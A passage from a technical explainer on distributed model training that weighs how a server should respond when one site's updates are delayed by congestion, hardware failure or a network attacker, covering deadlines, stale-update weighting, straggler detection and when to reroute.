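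The table shows the downside of each response to a delay at site D. In the second case, a relay holds everything D sends for an hour, but D still receives new models. In the third, every update from D in the last 100 rounds arrives an hour late. In the reduced-weight response, the server goes ahead without D and later divides D's update by 1 + τ.

| Response | One update 30 seconds late | All D's messages held for an hour | Last 100 updates each an hour late |
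|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for D | 30 seconds | 1 hour | 100 hours |
| Go on without D | 1 of D's updates | 6 of D's updates | 100 of D's updates |
| Accept D's updates at reduced weight | The update counts half | The 6 updates count as 1.6 | Each counts as 0.14, and the last 6 arrive after training ends |
| Share D's work among A, B and C | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 20 minutes | 5.6 hours |

A link running at 40% of its normal speed would explain why D's update is **30 seconds late**. Waiting wastes two minutes of computing time across the four sites, while leaving D out wastes ten minutes of its work. By that measure, the server should wait up to 150 seconds longer than normal. But an attacker could then delay every update by almost that long and make the run 24% slower. The 60-second deadline limits this slowdown to about 6%.

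If D's update is an hour late, congestion alone is a less likely cause, because even at a tenth of its normal speed the link would deliver the update in 200 seconds. A hardware failure, a broken link or an attack would explain the delay better, and a hash sent by the second route could show that D was still working. The server should continue without D in the meantime, because waiting would delay every site by an hour. If a second site then stopped sending updates, the run would stop for lack of a quorum, as it would under Kardam with f = 1.

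When the relay releases D's six updates, their staleness ranges from 6 down to 1. Accepting them at reduced weight preserves some of D's work but lets the attacker decide how much D counts. Recomputing the work elsewhere preserves D's influence, if the other sites are allowed to use its data. The server must first cancel D's original tasks, or the same data could count twice. A spare site could do the work without slowing the others. In tests of Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's engineers temporarily added up to 12 workers to a run with four, and the model's scores changed little.

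If D's updates are late only in the last tenth of the run, averages over the whole run would hide the problem, because 90% of D's updates arrived on time and the late ones make up only 2.5% of all updates. The final model could still lose much of what it learned from D. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a parameter settles at 1 with all four sites but at 0 without D. If the server goes on without D and each round moves the parameter 2% of the remaining distance to 0, only 13% of D's influence remains after 100 rounds. If the learning rate has already dropped to a tenth of its earlier value by this stage of the run, 82% remains.

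Operators therefore need to compare a site's recent delays with its own earlier ones. The last 100 rounds take about 17 hours, longer than any slowdown that Wu, Wang and colleagues report. Their system looks for lasting changes of at least 10% in the time per step, compares groups of machines that do the same work, then briefly pauses training to test suspect chips and links. It correctly diagnosed 498 of 499 test jobs, but none of them involved an attacker. An attacker might let test traffic through and delay only real updates. If operators discover the problem after training, they can return to a checkpoint from round 900 and repeat the last 100 rounds with D on another route.

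### When to change the response

Operators must choose a response without knowing how long a delay will last. Wu, Wang and colleagues built a system that does nothing at first. If the slowdown continues, it shifts work away from slow chips, then changes which machines use the slow links, and finally restarts the job on other machines. Restarting too early wastes time, because saving a checkpoint of a 100-billion-parameter model can take nearly 100 minutes, longer than the average slowdown they observed.

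They compare this to deciding whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how long the holiday will last. Someone who rents until the total rent equals the purchase price, then buys, spends at most about twice the lowest possible cost. Suppose moving D to another route would stop the four-site run for 20 minutes. Delays of 30 seconds per round add up to 20 minutes after 40 rounds, or about seven hours, so the operators should move D then. They should also keep the running total when the delays stop, because otherwise an attacker could delay 39 rounds, let one through on time and start again.
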